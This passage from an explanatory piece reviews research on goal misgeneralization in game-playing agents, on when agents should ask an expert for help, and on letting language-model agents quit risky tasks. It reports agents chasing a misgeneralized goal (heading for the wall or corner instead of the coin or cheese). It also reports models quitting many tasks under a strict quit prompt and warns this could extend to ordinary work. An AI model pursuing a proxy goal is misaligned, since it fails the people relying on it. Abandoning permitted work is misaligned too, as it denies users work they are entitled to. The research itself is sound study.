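Training on levels that separate the two goals can help if such levels are available. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) relies on this, but says that other assumptions may be needed when every level accessible before release fits both goals. Trinh and colleagues instead let the agent ask an expert, which was a second agent trained on the test levels. They compared three kinds of rule on 1,000 levels:

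- Five rules asked for help when the agent was unsure which action to take.
- Two used a shift detector called Deep SVDD, which scored either the image of the game or the agent's internal features.
- One asked at random, with the same probability at every step.

All of them did better than no help. But the rules based on uncertainty did worse than asking for help at random equally often, and the better of the two detectors only matched random asking. The agent was rarely unsure when it met the coin in an unusual place. It mostly asked for help after it had reached the wall and found no coin there, when it had already made the mistake. Random requests came earlier, when the expert could still guide it to the coin.

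To see what a good rule would look like, Trinh and colleagues trained two more on the test levels, which a builder couldn't normally do. Both far outperformed the others. The rule given the game's image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The rule given only the agent's internal features asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and seemed to react to ledges instead. The researchers concluded that the agent's features didn't represent the coin at all. A shift detector that uses a network's features can't detect what those features leave out, whatever its threshold.

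### When time spent is a useful signal

The same research group later tested both CoinRun and Maze, a game in which an agent looks for cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that if the cheese is always in the upper right corner during training, the agent goes to that corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. In the group's later tests, a very simple rule, under which the agent asked for help if it had spent a while on a level without solving it, did better than sophisticated OOD detectors. The study was still awaiting publication when the group announced this result, so it deserves less weight than the CoinRun experiment.

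A time-based feature can therefore help decide when to ask. Unlike a calendar date, time spent on a level resets with each new level, so it doesn't move steadily away from the reference data. A long time on a level is also directly linked to failure, because an agent that has learned the right goal would usually have finished sooner. If 99% of training levels took fewer than 200 steps, a rule that asks at step 200 will raise a false alarm on about 1% of similar levels, whether the agent plays them this year or in ten years.

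If later levels are longer but no harder, this rule will make the agent ask for help on many that it would have solved. The agent also can't ask early. That matters little in a game where it can turn back, but a surgical robot that asks for help only because an operation is taking too long may already have harmed the patient.

### Letting an agent quit

Sometimes no mentor is available, and the safest action is to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would stop if their instructions allowed it. In one example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith delivery access to a home. The agent can't be sure which Alice Smith the user means, and if it goes ahead, it may let in a stranger.

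The researchers gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks. The requests were harmless but left out important details, and the simulation was designed to make mistakes likely. They tested each model with three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

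Another language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Safety rose by an average of 0.17 with the second prompt and 0.40 with the third, which lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table compares the first and third prompts for five of the models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit with the third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
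| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 0.78 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 25% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, but it fell more for some models. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 on average and GPT-4o lost 0.31, while most of the open models became slightly more helpful and rarely quit. Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of its tasks but lost almost no helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest this is because agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

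That explanation may be right for these tasks, but all of them were designed to be risky, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same agents would abandon ordinary work. Read literally, the third prompt could stop an agent from sending almost any email, because it is hard to rule out every negative consequence. A fair test would add a safe version of each task, such as one where the user identifies Alice Smith by her phone number, and count how often the agent still quits.

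The prompt does avoid one cause of over-rejection, because it instructs the model to consider the possible effects of its actions instead of how unusual the input looks. A new date gives the agent no reason to stop unless the date affects the task.
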